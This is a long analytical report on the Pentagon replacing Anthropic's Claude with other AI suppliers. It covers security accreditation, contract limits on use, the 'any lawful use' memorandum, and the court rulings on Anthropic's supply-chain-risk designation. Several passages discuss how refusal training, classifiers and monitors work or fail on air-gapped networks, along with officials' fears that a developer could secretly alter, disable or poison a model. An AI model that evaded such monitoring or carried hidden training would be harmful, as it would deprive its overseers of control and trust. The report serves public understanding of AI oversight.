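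Claude is unlikely to return to these networks soon. A district judge ruled against Anthropic's exclusion in August, but a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting on September 25, according to Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

### The case for several suppliers

Michael's main argument for using several suppliers would apply even if the Pentagon had never quarreled with Anthropic. The leading model changes every few months, and a military tied to one developer would be stuck if that developer fell behind. A second argument is that a supplier has less power to insist on limits if the Pentagon can replace it. Michael told CNBC that the Pentagon had learned its one partner "didn't really want to work with us in the way we wanted." An official admitted to Axios that the fight was a useful way to set the tone for talks with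 the other three developers.

Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon policy adviser now at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, supports the change for a different reason. She told DefenseScoop that people who can compare several models' answers will learn faster that the systems differ and make mistakes. She also wants the Pentagon to train users against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. Having several models helps only if users compare them, and a planner in a hurry may accept the first answer.

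Users' opinions of the replacements vary, and most of the published ones come from people with a stake. In May Federal News Network reported that people across the government widely considered Claude better than its competitors, and that military users had been slow to give it up. In September Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok much faster than both. Michael had a motive to praise the substitutes, since he had led the negotiations with Anthropic and the Pentagon was still in court with the company. But he may well be right, because Maven's users were comparing new models with a version of Claude that was probably several months old.

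Two anonymous officials gave Vincent less partisan accounts, though both were talking about GenAI.mil. One refuses to look at staff work that hasn't been run through AI at least once. The other pays for Claude at home and said it does in 20 minutes what takes four hours on government systems. That official blamed the platform's missing features, including access to e-mail, and did not criticize its models. A better model would not help much until the Pentagon adds those features.

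### Why there are so few suppliers

OpenAI's models were authorized for Secret data through Microsoft for a full year while Claude was the only model in use on the military's classified systems, so something other than accreditation kept them out. In February 2026 an OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that classified work would require a new or modified agreement, so the company had not yet settled its own terms. Palantir had also built Claude into Maven, and users liked it, which probably left commanders with little reason to pay for a second model.

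The speed of the replacement also suggests that a strict process can move fast for a supplier that a powerful customer has already chosen. Once the Pentagon wanted other developers, ChatGPT and Grok were running on Maven within about half a year, while Anthropic's facility clearance alone had taken 18 months. Unlike when Anthropic started, Palantir's platform already had its approvals and the defense secretary wanted the change.

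GenAI.mil, which is unclassified, offers a rough comparison. It too had only one model, Gemini, for almost nine months, although officials had planned for four suppliers from the start and IL5 requirements are less strict than those for a Secret network. Reliance on a single model can therefore result from ordinary delays in testing and contracting, even where nobody needs a clearance.

Accreditation probably does more to limit the number of hosts. A host has to build data centers cut off from the internet, fill them with AI chips, staff them with cleared people and get them approved. Few companies can pay for that before they have customers. Four of the eight companies in the May agreements already owned large clouds, and the smaller developers on the list depend on companies like them. The Pentagon also kept Palantir's platform when it changed the models inside Maven, so it has more developers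 to choose from than before but depends no less on Palantir to connect them to users.

Money and computing power had narrowed the field of developers before any security review. The Pentagon awarded its 2025 prototype contracts to four companies that it described as leading the development of the most advanced models, and few others could afford to train one. The contracts then made it easier for those four to anticipate what the Pentagon would want to buy next. According to The Intercept, they could receive test datasets for military tasks, briefings on missions and threats, and the Pentagon's plans for adopting AI. In return, they would brief officials on their models and on where the technology was heading.

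Quality better explains why users preferred Claude than why they had no other model. If the other models had been far worse, moving 90% of the work to them in about six months would have caused obvious trouble, but Michael described the change as "great". Users may have had trouble he did not mention, and the Pentagon has published no test comparing the models on classified tasks.

The evidence suggests that accreditation explains the small number of hosts better than the small number of developers. Reflection will be a useful test because it has an agreement and a customer that wants open models, but it had no 2025 contract and does not run a large cloud. If it has a working system on a Secret network within a year, the approvals are a modest barrier for a newcomer with official support. If it is still waiting for approval then, they matter more than the larger companies' experience suggests.

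### Developers outside the announcements

Anthropic is the most prominent developer missing from the May list, but the Pentagon's exclusion of the company hasn't ended the government's interest in its technology. In August, the district court noted that officials were discussing collaboration with Anthropic on its newer model, Mythos, in a range of sensitive contexts.

Other developers' models may be present without any agreement if their weights can be downloaded. Microsoft tells government customers that they can run open-source models from its catalog on its platform. Meta is not among the eight, but its Llama models are available for download, so a host could offer them to an agency without either having to announce it. This also makes foreign open models harder to track than foreign companies.

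Intermediaries are even less visible. Ask Sage sells an interface that lets officials query several approved models and search their own restricted documents. The analytics company BigBear.ai bought it for $250 million in November 2025. In April, Ask Sage had 14,000 subscribed teams at 27 agencies, according to German. Its founder, Nicolas Chaillan, said that new government subscriptions had leveled off since January, soon after the Pentagon launched its own platform. Companies like this can help smaller developers reach government users, but they can lose their market if the Pentagon offers the same models itself.

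The Pentagon announces the developers it admits but does not publish a list of those it turned down or each model's share of the classified work. A developer missing from the announcements may have failed a security review, refused the contract terms or never applied, and outsiders usually can't tell which.

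## What contracts and company documents say about safeguards

Anthropic lost its classified work over contract terms, despite its security approvals. These terms matter because a developer has few other ways to limit how its model is used on a network it cannot reach. A court order describes Anthropic's arrangements in detail. OpenAI has published parts of its contract, and the government has released a redacted version. Outsiders know Google's and xAI's terms for classified work only through the press.

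### Which safeguards survive an air gap

Training is the safeguard that survives best, because its effects are in the weights. A model trained to refuse a request will refuse it on a Secret network too, unless someone with access to the weights retrains it. But a government model may have been trained to refuse less. The consumer version of ChatGPT refuses to rank targets for drone strikes, as Biddle found, while a military planner might have a lawful reason to ask. The developer has to decide before delivery which refusals to remove, and can change that decision later only by supplying a new model. The model also can't check who is asking or whether a commander has approved the request, so training works better against requests that are always wrong than against those that are wrong only in some circumstances.

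This safeguard survives because the developer trains it into the model, and the Pentagon distrusts it for much the same reason. In Anthropic's lawsuit, government lawyers argued that the company could secretly train its "moral and policy judgments" into a future model. The judge found no articulable basis for expecting sabotage.

Automatic filters can still run on an air-gapped network, but the developer usually loses control over them. Built In's *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* explains that many are classifiers, small models that monitor the main one and can block it from doing certain things. Claude Gov's monitor scores prompts but doesn't block anything. A host can copy the filters onto its network along with the model, but the developer then can't adjust them from outside and depends on the host to keep them switched on.

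Anthropic mostly can't monitor this use itself, because it sees neither those scores nor the prompts. The government or the host might review the scores, but nothing public shows that either does. In February 2026, one source told Axios that Anthropic could see enough to be confident that the Pentagon was following the company's policies, but another source doubted it. The undisputed facts in the court order support the second source. According to The Intercept, Amodei told Bloomberg News that he did not know whether Claude had been involved in a US airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren.

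According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, by January 2026 Anthropic's usage policy for Pentagon work was looser than its commercial one. It allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but it had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The companies that ran the platforms had agreed to the policy, so a contract between two private firms could be the only safeguard against a banned use by the military. Anthropic would have had to learn of a breach from the platform operator, a whistleblower or the press.

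Merely asking about a model's military use could hurt its developer. Michael complained that Anthropic's leadership had questioned Claude's use in a military operation, and he cited the episode when he justified excluding the company. An unnamed executive had apparently raised the question with a software vendor. Amodei had already told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

A developer's own staff can work on an air-gapped network if they hold clearances and the contract allows it. Anthropic's role was limited to supplying the model and responding to feedback. OpenAI negotiated a larger role, with engineers working alongside military users and safety researchers also involved. But a cleared engineer who saw a worrying use could not simply describe it to colleagues who lacked a clearance or a need to know, so the company's leaders might be unable to act on it.

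### The January 2026 memorandum

The Department of War (2026) adopted the "any lawful use" policy in an AI strategy memorandum from Hegseth dated January 9. The memorandum directs the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". The under secretary for acquisition had 180 days, until July 8, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

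That requirement covers tools for drafting slides as well as tools for choosing targets. A source told Axios that it hardly mattered for unclassified work because nobody would be building autonomous weapons there. On classified networks, the developer gives up its contractual limits and also loses most of its technical ones.

The rest of the memorandum favors speed. It requires the Pentagon to have vendors' latest models within 30 days of their public release, and makes the ability to deliver them that fast a primary criterion for buying. Thirty days leaves little time to test a replacement model, move it across an air gap and authorize it. A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive requirements that do not come from statute, and Hegseth names authorizations to operate, testing and contracting among the possible "blockers". He also writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh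 the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means training a model to follow human intentions reliably.

Hegseth also wants to exclude models with ideological "tuning" that stops them from answering truthfully, and he ordered benchmarks for "model objectivity" within 90 days. The memorandum does not explain how to tell such tuning from safety training, so a refusal to help pick targets could count as evidence of either, depending on who writes the benchmark.

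Lee, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Pentagon Releases Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, interpret the policy to mean that no usage limits should apply beyond those in statute. They are lawyers at Covington, which advises contractors, and when they wrote in February, the Pentagon had not released the clause. They also note that Congress told the department, in the fiscal 2026 defense act, to develop frameworks for applying ethical principles when it buys AI models. So the memorandum does not settle what "responsible AI" means, though it shows how the current leadership will probably interpret the law.

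The clause reverses the government's usual approach. Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) explains that the government most often buys AI as ordinary commercial software, on commercial terms. That approach suits vendors with their own usage policies. The General Services Administration has proposed a clause for other agencies that is closer to the Pentagon's rule. The draft, open for comment until March 20, would give the government an irrevocable license to use an AI system for any lawful government purpose, according to Ward & Berry's *Navigating the GSA’s Proposed AI Procurement Clause*. It also has an "eyes off" standard for government data, as Subject to Inquiry (2026) reported. That standard would protect agencies' information but would probably also make it harder for a developer to notice misuse, even on a connected system.

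### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

| | Anthropic (before its exclusion) | OpenAI | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on use | No mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare | All lawful purposes, with wording on surveillance and weapons | Any lawful government purpose, with wording on surveillance and weapons | All lawful use; no limits reported |
| Filters | Risk scores only; no blocking | OpenAI keeps "full discretion" | Google must help change them on request | Not known |
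| Developer's staff | Supply the model and answer feedback | Cleared engineers and safety researchers | Not known | Not known |
| Where the model runs | Hosts' classified systems | Cloud only, not on devices in the field | Classified networks | Classified networks |
| Right to stop or object | By contract, with no technical means | Can terminate if the government breaks the terms | No veto over lawful operational decisions | Not known |
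| Evidence | Court order | Company statement and redacted contract | Press reports of a classified contract | Anonymous sources |

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. The contract text the company published is narrower. It bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so that sentence does not require human control where no existing rule does.

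The same passage relies on a 2023 Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons. Bloomberg Government summarized the department's policy as requiring "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which leaves commanders considerable discretion. OpenAI says that its contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so later changes would not loosen its limits. The excerpt supports this for the weapons directive, which it cites by date. It gives no date for the other regulations and policies, so the government could argue that those limits change whenever the rules do.

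OpenAI strengthened its surveillance terms after criticism. The first version prohibited "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, which seemed to allow monitoring with some constraints. On March 2, three days after the deal, OpenAI announced an added term that the system must not be "intentionally used" for domestic surveillance, including through personal data bought from companies. The addition closed a large gap, but the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave a smaller one for unintended surveillance. Amodei had warned the Pentagon that an AI system might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

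The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. This commitment may not affect the OpenAI models that intelligence agencies get through Microsoft, since Microsoft sells those separately.

It is less clear how OpenAI trains the models it supplies. One contract document released by the government describes "OpenAI Mission Models", made for national security work, as having "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says it rejected that phrase, and a Pentagon spokesperson said no active contract with the company contains it. These denials are plausible because OpenAI had an obvious reason to object. But the February 27 amendment still has a heading for testing and refining these Mission Models, and the government redacted everything under it. OpenAI says it does not supply models without safety training, but a model with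 safety training could still refuse much less than the public version.

Google's terms come from a report by The Information, which other outlets repeated. Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* reports that the full contract is classified. eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* quotes the two sides as agreeing that the system "should not" power autonomous weapons or mass surveillance inside the United States "without appropriate human oversight and control". The clause also mentions target selection, which OpenAI's published terms do not. But "should not" is weaker than "shall not", and the oversight qualification could be read as permitting mass surveillance that a person supervises.

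Google must also help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) therefore described the contract as more permissive than OpenAI's. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, called the limits "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". He had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, according to Fortune (2026), but the reported wording supports his description. Google's spokesperson said the company remained committed to the consensus against both uses without appropriate human oversight.

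A company can also limit its role by declining projects, which requires no access to a classified network. In February, Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, Tom's Hardware reported.

There is hardly any evidence about xAI's safeguards. A senior official told Axios in February that one developer was "ok with 'all lawful use' at any classification level", and another source identified it as xAI. The company did not comment. Fortune reported in May that OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had agreed to terms similar to Google's. The terms seem unlikely to be very similar if OpenAI really controls its own filters and Google does not. The Intercept found no oversight section in the Google and xAI documents it received, but the government had not yet released either company's classified agreement.

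### The argument over vendor limits

The case for leaving the decision to the government begins with accountability. Voters elect the president and Congress, Congress writes the laws, and courts can enforce them, while a company's executives answer to its investors. If a vendor's contract forbids something the law allows, the vendor has made military policy without being elected. The vendor also lacks the classified information that might justify a particular operation.

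One practical objection is that several vendors could each set different limits, and a commander would have to know which model each program used. Another is that a developer's consent might come too late in a crisis. Michael told the court that at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its red lines. That is one side's account of a negotiation, but it explains why officials spoke of a veto. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) quotes Michael as concluding that one company should not hold the military's rules and policies.

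Some critics of military AI agree with part of this. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, objects to models with few safeguards, but she also told Biddle that it was worrying to let private corporations settle questions of warfare that are the state's responsibility. An article in Lawfare asks readers to imagine a later president whose AI supplier refuses to support asylum processing or civil rights enforcement, and argues that the president should be able to drop the supplier.

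However, Anthropic asked for less than the word "veto" suggests. It wanted to rule out two kinds of use in advance, and Amodei said it had never objected to a particular military operation. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. A vendor can't veto what a customer does if the customer has alternatives, and Anthropic had leverage because its model was the only one the military was using on its classified systems. The Pentagon has since reduced that dependence. The "any lawful use" clause goes further than it needs to to prevent a vendor veto, because it also stops a cautious developer and a willing military customer from agreeing on a narrower contract.

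The developer's best argument is that it probably knows more than the government about whether a model is reliable enough for a given use, which is a separate question from whether the use is lawful. In a January 2026 e-mail, Amodei wrote that Anthropic's proposals came from its knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". Aircraft manufacturers state the loads and speeds at which their planes become unsafe, and few people would call that interference in defense policy.

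The argument is stronger for AI than for aircraft in one respect, because nobody can calculate in advance how a model will respond to every situation. A source told Axios that developers don't fully understand how their models will behave in certain scenarios, and asked whether a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe was worth taking.

But ignorance about rare failures weakens the developer's claim as well as strengthening it. If Anthropic can't predict these failures, the Pentagon could learn more about them than the company knows by testing the system on its own tasks. Military commanders also accept risks that a manufacturer would not, sometimes for good reason. Axios gave the example of an autonomous weapon that could stop a dangerous drone swarm but had a small chance of firing on a civilian flight. A developer can estimate how often the system makes mistakes, but it is not especially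 qualified to decide how many are acceptable when soldiers are under attack.

Concerns about reliability are also a good reason to keep a model away from lethal autonomous weapons, but they give less support to Anthropic's limit on mass surveillance. The objection to mass surveillance is partly that the model might gather too much by mistake, but mostly about what the government should be allowed to do. Anthropic told the court that dropping its limits would "contradict our deeply held values". That is a legitimate reason for a company to refuse to sell, but it doesn't give the company special expertise in what the government should be allowed to do.

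A developer could share what it knows without having any right to object. The 2025 agreements called for all four companies to run risk-forecasting exercises for the Pentagon and warn it of dangers in future models. Khlaaf sees a conflict of interest in companies reporting the risks of their own products, and wants independent assessors. A company's warning is still useful if the official who receives it can check it and has to respond, but the published documents don't require commanders to check warnings or respond to them.

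The two sides may have been closer than their public statements suggested. The Pentagon offered Anthropic terms that included some of the company's own language on surveillance and autonomy, according to Bloomberg Government. Anthropic rejected the offer because it thought the department could set the restrictions aside whenever it considered that necessary. This and Michael's account of the telephone call suggest that much of the dispute was about whether the Pentagon would need Anthropic's approval for exceptions.

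### Whether OpenAI's safety stack is enough

OpenAI says it avoided the dispute by accepting all lawful purposes and enforcing its red lines with a "safety stack", a set of protections, including classifiers, that it runs around the model. If the stack works as described, it is a clear improvement on Claude Gov because it would let someone block a plainly forbidden request. But it does not fully answer Amodei's argument, which also concerns lawful requests that the model handles badly.

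A classifier that screens for forbidden activity might block a request to track a named American's movements. But if an analyst lawfully asks whether a satellite image shows a missile launcher and the model mistakes a farm vehicle for one, the classifier would not catch the error, because the request breaks no rule and the answer looks normal. It would also struggle to tell whether an agency had collected records legally, because that information may not be in the prompt.

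The ban on running models outside the cloud does more for reliability. It keeps OpenAI's models off the computers inside drones, where a weapon might have to act without a connection. OpenAI's conclusion that its models therefore can't power fully autonomous weapons is too strong. Cloud networks can also run automated decision-making systems, as Bloomberg Government pointed out, although they are easier to control or cut off. A model in a data center could rank targets and send the list to other software that acts on it. Whether a person had to review the list would depend on Pentagon rules, not on where the model ran.

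A classified cloud has no connection to OpenAI's own systems, so the company can't run or update its classifiers there the way it does for the public. Cleared staff would have to do this inside the network, using only the records they are allowed to see. OpenAI has not disclosed how many people do this, or whether they can inspect prompts. Some military users now reach its models through Palantir's Maven, and there is no public evidence of whether the full safety stack works there.

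It is also unclear whether OpenAI or the Pentagon would prevail if OpenAI's safety stack blocked a lawful request. OpenAI claims full discretion over its safeguards, while the contract lets the Pentagon use its systems for every lawful purpose. The June 2026 presidential memorandum adds to the conflict by barring companies from materially modifying a fielded system without approval. Updating a classifier to refuse more requests might well count as such a modification, in which case OpenAI would need permission to tighten its own safeguard.

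OpenAI's last resort is to terminate the contract if the government breaks the terms. It would need evidence from a classified network to do so, and would risk the treatment Anthropic received. Amodei called OpenAI's arrangement "safety theater" in an internal memo, but he was writing about a rival on the night it replaced his company. The best evidence against his criticism might be in the "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's contract, which the government has fully redacted.

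### Limits that would bind every supplier

Contracts are a poor place to settle these questions, even if both parties mean what they write. In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, Tillipman (2026) calls the present approach "regulation by contract" and describes it as flexible but "profoundly inadequate". OpenAI and the Pentagon rewrote their surveillance terms within three days. The change was an improvement, but two parties can weaken a contract just as quickly, and on a classified program they need not announce it.

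Advocates have asked Congress for rules instead. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a technology advocacy group, proposed a "five-second rule" that would guarantee human operators at least a few seconds to consider an AI weapon's action. It also wanted Congress to verify AI systems before agencies award contracts. The Future of Life Institute, another advocacy group, asked for more openness about companies' dealings with the Pentagon. Axios reported in late April 2026 that Congress was far from passing any such safeguards.

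Unlike the limits each company negotiates, a ban passed by Congress on a particular use would apply to all of OpenAI's, Google's and xAI's models without anyone having to renegotiate a contract, because all three companies have reportedly agreed to lawful use.

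## What the court record shows about excluding a cleared developer

The Pentagon excluded Anthropic under procurement laws that let it bar a supplier whatever approvals the supplier holds, so it did not have to revoke the company's clearance. Nothing in the court record suggests that a security agency doubted the clearance or Claude's authorizations. Anthropic challenged the exclusion in two federal courts, winning in California in August and losing in Washington in September.

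The lawsuits brought out internal documents, but each side chose what to submit. The Pentagon assembled the official record of its own decision, and nearly every document in it supporting the exclusion dates from March 2 or 3, after Hegseth had announced the outcome. The one earlier supporting document, a vendor's due diligence report, contains no evidence of the alleged risks, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Judge Rita Lin decided the case without a trial, so nobody questioned the Anthropic executives whose sworn statements describe the company's technology.

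### From the ultimatum to the removal order

The break took less than two weeks:

- February 24: Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk. He also raised the opposite threat of using the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private companies to meet national defense needs, to make Anthropic supply Claude without its limits.
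- February 26: Amodei publicly refused.
- February 27: About an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency, on social media, to stop using Anthropic's technology. He allowed the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any commercial business with Anthropic.
- March 3: Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two separate laws. The company received the notice the next day.
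- March 5: The Pentagon's chief information officer gave its components 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems, and told them to write the ban into defense contracts.
- March 9: Anthropic sued in California and petitioned the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit.

Civilian agencies acted within hours of Trump's post. The Treasury, the State Department and the General Services Administration cut off Anthropic's models. On February 28 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to authorize a Claude model because the ban prohibited its use.

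Negotiations continued, and on March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael e-mailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

### Two laws for excluding a supplier

Congress passed the older of the two laws, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, in 2010, because it feared that a globalized technology industry had left the Pentagon open to attack through its suppliers. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions for applying it described the danger as sabotage or subversion by foreign intelligence services, terrorists or "other hostile elements". The newer law, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review* calls it rarely used, so the judges had little precedent to follow.

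| | 2010 law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | 2018 law (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of the risk | An "adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it | "Any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Who can use it | The defense secretary | The defense secretary and the heads of other agencies |
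| Reach | National security systems and the technology bought for them | Information technology more generally |
| Required steps | Consult officials; find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available; explain this to Congress | Similar findings, but also notice to the company and a chance to respond, which an agency can postpone in an emergency |
| Where a company can challenge it | An ordinary federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days of the notice |

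*Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains the 60-day limit, which is one reason Anthropic had to litigate in two courts at once.

Neither law covers everything Hegseth announced on February 27. The 2010 law does not let him bar defense contractors from using Claude in unrelated commercial work, and the government conceded in court that he had no statutory authority for that part of his order. But he did not withdraw it, and law firms warned contractors that they might be safer if they reconsidered their relationship with Anthropic.

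### The Michael memo and Anthropic's answer

Hegseth's decision relied on a four-page memorandum that Michael wrote on March 2. Michael was also negotiating the contract with Anthropic, so the official who assessed the risk was a party to the dispute.

Some of his concerns were technical. He wrote that AI models are easy to manipulate and that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation if it thought someone had crossed its red lines. He also warned of "drift", in which a model gets worse as its developer adds new data. In his view, the Pentagon would be depending on a black box controlled by a hostile company.

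Michael's other concerns were about Anthropic's behavior. He said the risk grew when the company insisted on limits stricter than the law, and again when it asked for what he called an approval role in operations. He also thought Anthropic had used the talks for publicity. His last concern was that its leadership had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Anthropic put media reports in the record that connect this episode to the January 3 capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and describe the company raising concerns with Palantir, according to *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an account of the Washington ruling by the small news site Bot Mutiny.

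Anthropic's technical answer was strong. The company can't remotely shut down deployed models because it has no access to them, and a model whose weights never change can't drift. Michael identified nothing Anthropic had done to stop the operation.

The government then changed its argument. In a March 17 declaration, Michael still thought it reasonably likely that Anthropic would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. His next declaration, a week later, discussed only the danger of updates. By summer, government lawyers were arguing that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. They conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other black-box model and that the difference was the government's lack of trust in the company.

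The worry about future versions is more reasonable than the worry about a remote shutdown, because the Pentagon's tests might miss a flaw hidden in a model during training. But they might miss such a flaw in any developer's model. The Pentagon had also audited the Anthropic technology it was already using, and the government did not claim to have found anything malicious.

### The California judgment

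On August 27, Lin ruled for Anthropic on all but one of its main claims.

Her most important finding was that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. Anthropic had to show that it spoke on a matter of public concern, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government could still have won by proving that it would have done the same thing had Anthropic said nothing. Its lawyers argued that it would have, because Anthropic's refusal of the contract term created the same risk whether or not the company talked to the press.

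Lin rejected this for two main reasons. Anthropic's limits had applied for two years while the Pentagon praised its work and granted it a high-level clearance. The government had also told her that the risk of a secretly altered model existed "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". If so, Anthropic could not have avoided the exclusion by signing.

The two years of use without dispute are the weaker argument for retaliation. Hegseth adopted the "any lawful use" policy only in January 2026, so limits the Pentagon had tolerated before could have become a real obstacle. The best evidence of retaliation is that the government went much further than it needed to if it only wanted to end a contract. It banned Anthropic from agencies with no military role and tried to cut it off from private customers. It announced all of this on social media before any official had assessed the risk, in posts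 that attacked the company's ideology.

Lin also found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to due process. Officials had publicly labeled the company a danger and taken away its right to compete for federal work without first sharing the evidence or letting it respond. Advance notice could have made a difference, because the main concern in the memo, a remote shutdown, rested on a mistake that Anthropic could easily have corrected.

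Lin held that Anthropic did not meet the 2010 law's definition of a supply-chain risk, because Congress was concerned with covert attacks and Anthropic had stated its limits openly. The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. The law requires a discussion of less intrusive measures, but Hegseth's six identical letters to congressional committees did not include one. The Pentagon's regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote it. Michael explained that reorganizations in 2025 had given his office responsibility for AI risks, but the Pentagon had not amended the regulation.

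Anthropic lost its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. Neither side disputed that the Pentagon could stop buying Claude, and the ruling left it free to do so.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration's policies, thinks Lin undervalued the military's need for certainty (*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, 2026). He agrees with her that invoking national security should not end a court's review, but argues that a vendor that reserves control over lawful military uses of its product creates uncertainty for the commanders who rely on it. That is a good reason to choose another vendor, but less clearly a reason to bar the company from agencies without military commanders.

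### Agencies that used Mythos during the ban

Anthropic's Mythos model was part of the reason Lin suspected that the security concerns were a pretext. On April 7, five weeks after the designation, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which offered the model for defensive cybersecurity work. The company briefed senior officials at several agencies and later gave government partners access. On April 17, Amodei discussed possible collaboration with senior White House officials, and Anthropic described the talks in its evidence as constructive.

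Around the same time, according to news reports, the NSA and NASA had begun deploying Mythos, and the White House budget office was preparing procedures for other agencies to use it. This evidence is thin because the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California took it from press articles and did not specify in its order how many people used the model, for what purposes, or on which networks.

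NASA and the NSA were in different positions. NASA, a civilian agency, had cut off at least some access to Anthropic's services after Trump's order, but it was free to return once Lin suspended that order on March 26. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, and Hegseth's designation under the 2018 law was still in force because Lin had no power over it. The NSA may have had an exception for defensive work. Or it may not have been buying anything, since the 2018 law regulates procurement and Anthropic gave national security customers some of its help for free. The court's order does not settle this, and the government submitted no evidence on why it would want such a partner.

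Lin thought that officials would not work with a company they believed to be a saboteur. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because an agency can test, in a closed setting, a model that finds software flaws without trusting its developer in a war. The NSA is also better equipped than most agencies to check what it installs. Still, if the NSA could manage the risk that way, the Pentagon had a less intrusive measure to consider before excluding the company.

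### The D.C. Circuit's decision

The Washington case concerned only the designation under the 2018 law. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend that designation while the case continued. The judges weighed the financial harm to one company against the danger of courts managing how the Pentagon gets AI during an active military conflict, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Hegseth reaffirmed the designation on June 3, and Anthropic filed a second, protective petition against that decision, according to Foretek's *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (2026).

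Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that at the May hearing Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao doubted they could second-guess Hegseth's decision. They suggested that an unpredictable model from a vendor the government distrusted might be enough of a risk to justify the label, but Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson sharply criticized the decision.

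In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit ruled 2-1 for the Pentagon on September 25. Katsas wrote the opinion, which Rao joined. It relies largely on two verbs in the definition of a supply-chain risk. Katsas read "manipulate" to mean skillfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it, so neither word requires a bad motive. The majority concluded that a company that shapes Claude through training, and can make it unavailable for some lawful uses, poses a risk of manipulating the product so as to deny its function. The majority had no reason to doubt that Anthropic's intentions were noble, but thought them irrelevant.

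Anthropic's lack of access to deployed models did not change this conclusion. Katsas reasoned that the Pentagon cannot use AI that stays "trapped in amber", so it will need new versions, each trained by Anthropic. Lin reached the opposite conclusion from the same facts, because the Pentagon tests each version and decides when to install it. Katsas is right that the military can't keep an old model for long, especially when Hegseth wants new ones within 30 days of release. But his reasoning does not explain why testing new versions would be an adequate safeguard against Anthropic's competitors but not against Anthropic.

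The majority rejected Anthropic's other arguments too:

- Less intrusive measures: Hegseth could choose a clean break over a slow and uncertain review of every way the Pentagon's contractors might use Claude.
- Notice: Any mistake in skipping advance notice was harmless. The Pentagon sent its supporting material on March 19, Anthropic responded, and Hegseth still refused to change his mind.
- Due process: The need to move quickly allowed the Pentagon to hear Anthropic after the exclusion.
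- Free speech: Anthropic's advocacy is protected speech, but the Pentagon excluded it for refusing an essential contract term.

The ruling on notice is the hardest to accept. By June, Hegseth had committed himself publicly and the Pentagon was well into replacing Claude, so his refusal to reverse course then is weak evidence of what he would have done if Anthropic had been able to correct Michael's mistakes in February.

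Henderson dissented over the definition. Because "manipulate" follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", she read it as covering only similar acts of deliberate subversion by deception. In her view, the law was not meant for a contractor that openly enforces its own terms. Clearinghouse's case summary reports that she found Anthropic did fall within the definition, but this appears to be a mistake, since both Bot Mutiny and CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) quote her reaching the opposite conclusion. CCIA, a technology trade association, had supported Anthropic in court.

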